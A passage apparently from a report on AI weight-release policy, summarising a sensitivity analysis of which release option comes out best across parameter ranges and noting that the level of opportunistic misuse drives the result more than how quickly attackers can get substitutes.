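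He then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period in 31.3%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%.

These percentages are shares of the combinations he chose, not the odds that a policy is right. Narrowing the ranges of values cut the share for keeping control to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%, almost level with the share for publishing immediately with safeguards. Anyone could make their preferred policy look better by choosing suitable ranges.

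In this model, whether keeping control is best depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly attackers can get substitutes. Keeping control was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for access to substitutes, and in 12.9% in the fastest quarter. Between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse, the share rose from 2.5% to 38.2%. A developer that knows only the open-weight lag is therefore missing the more important input. Nobody has yet measured how many attackers would depend on an easy public release, or how much harm they would do.
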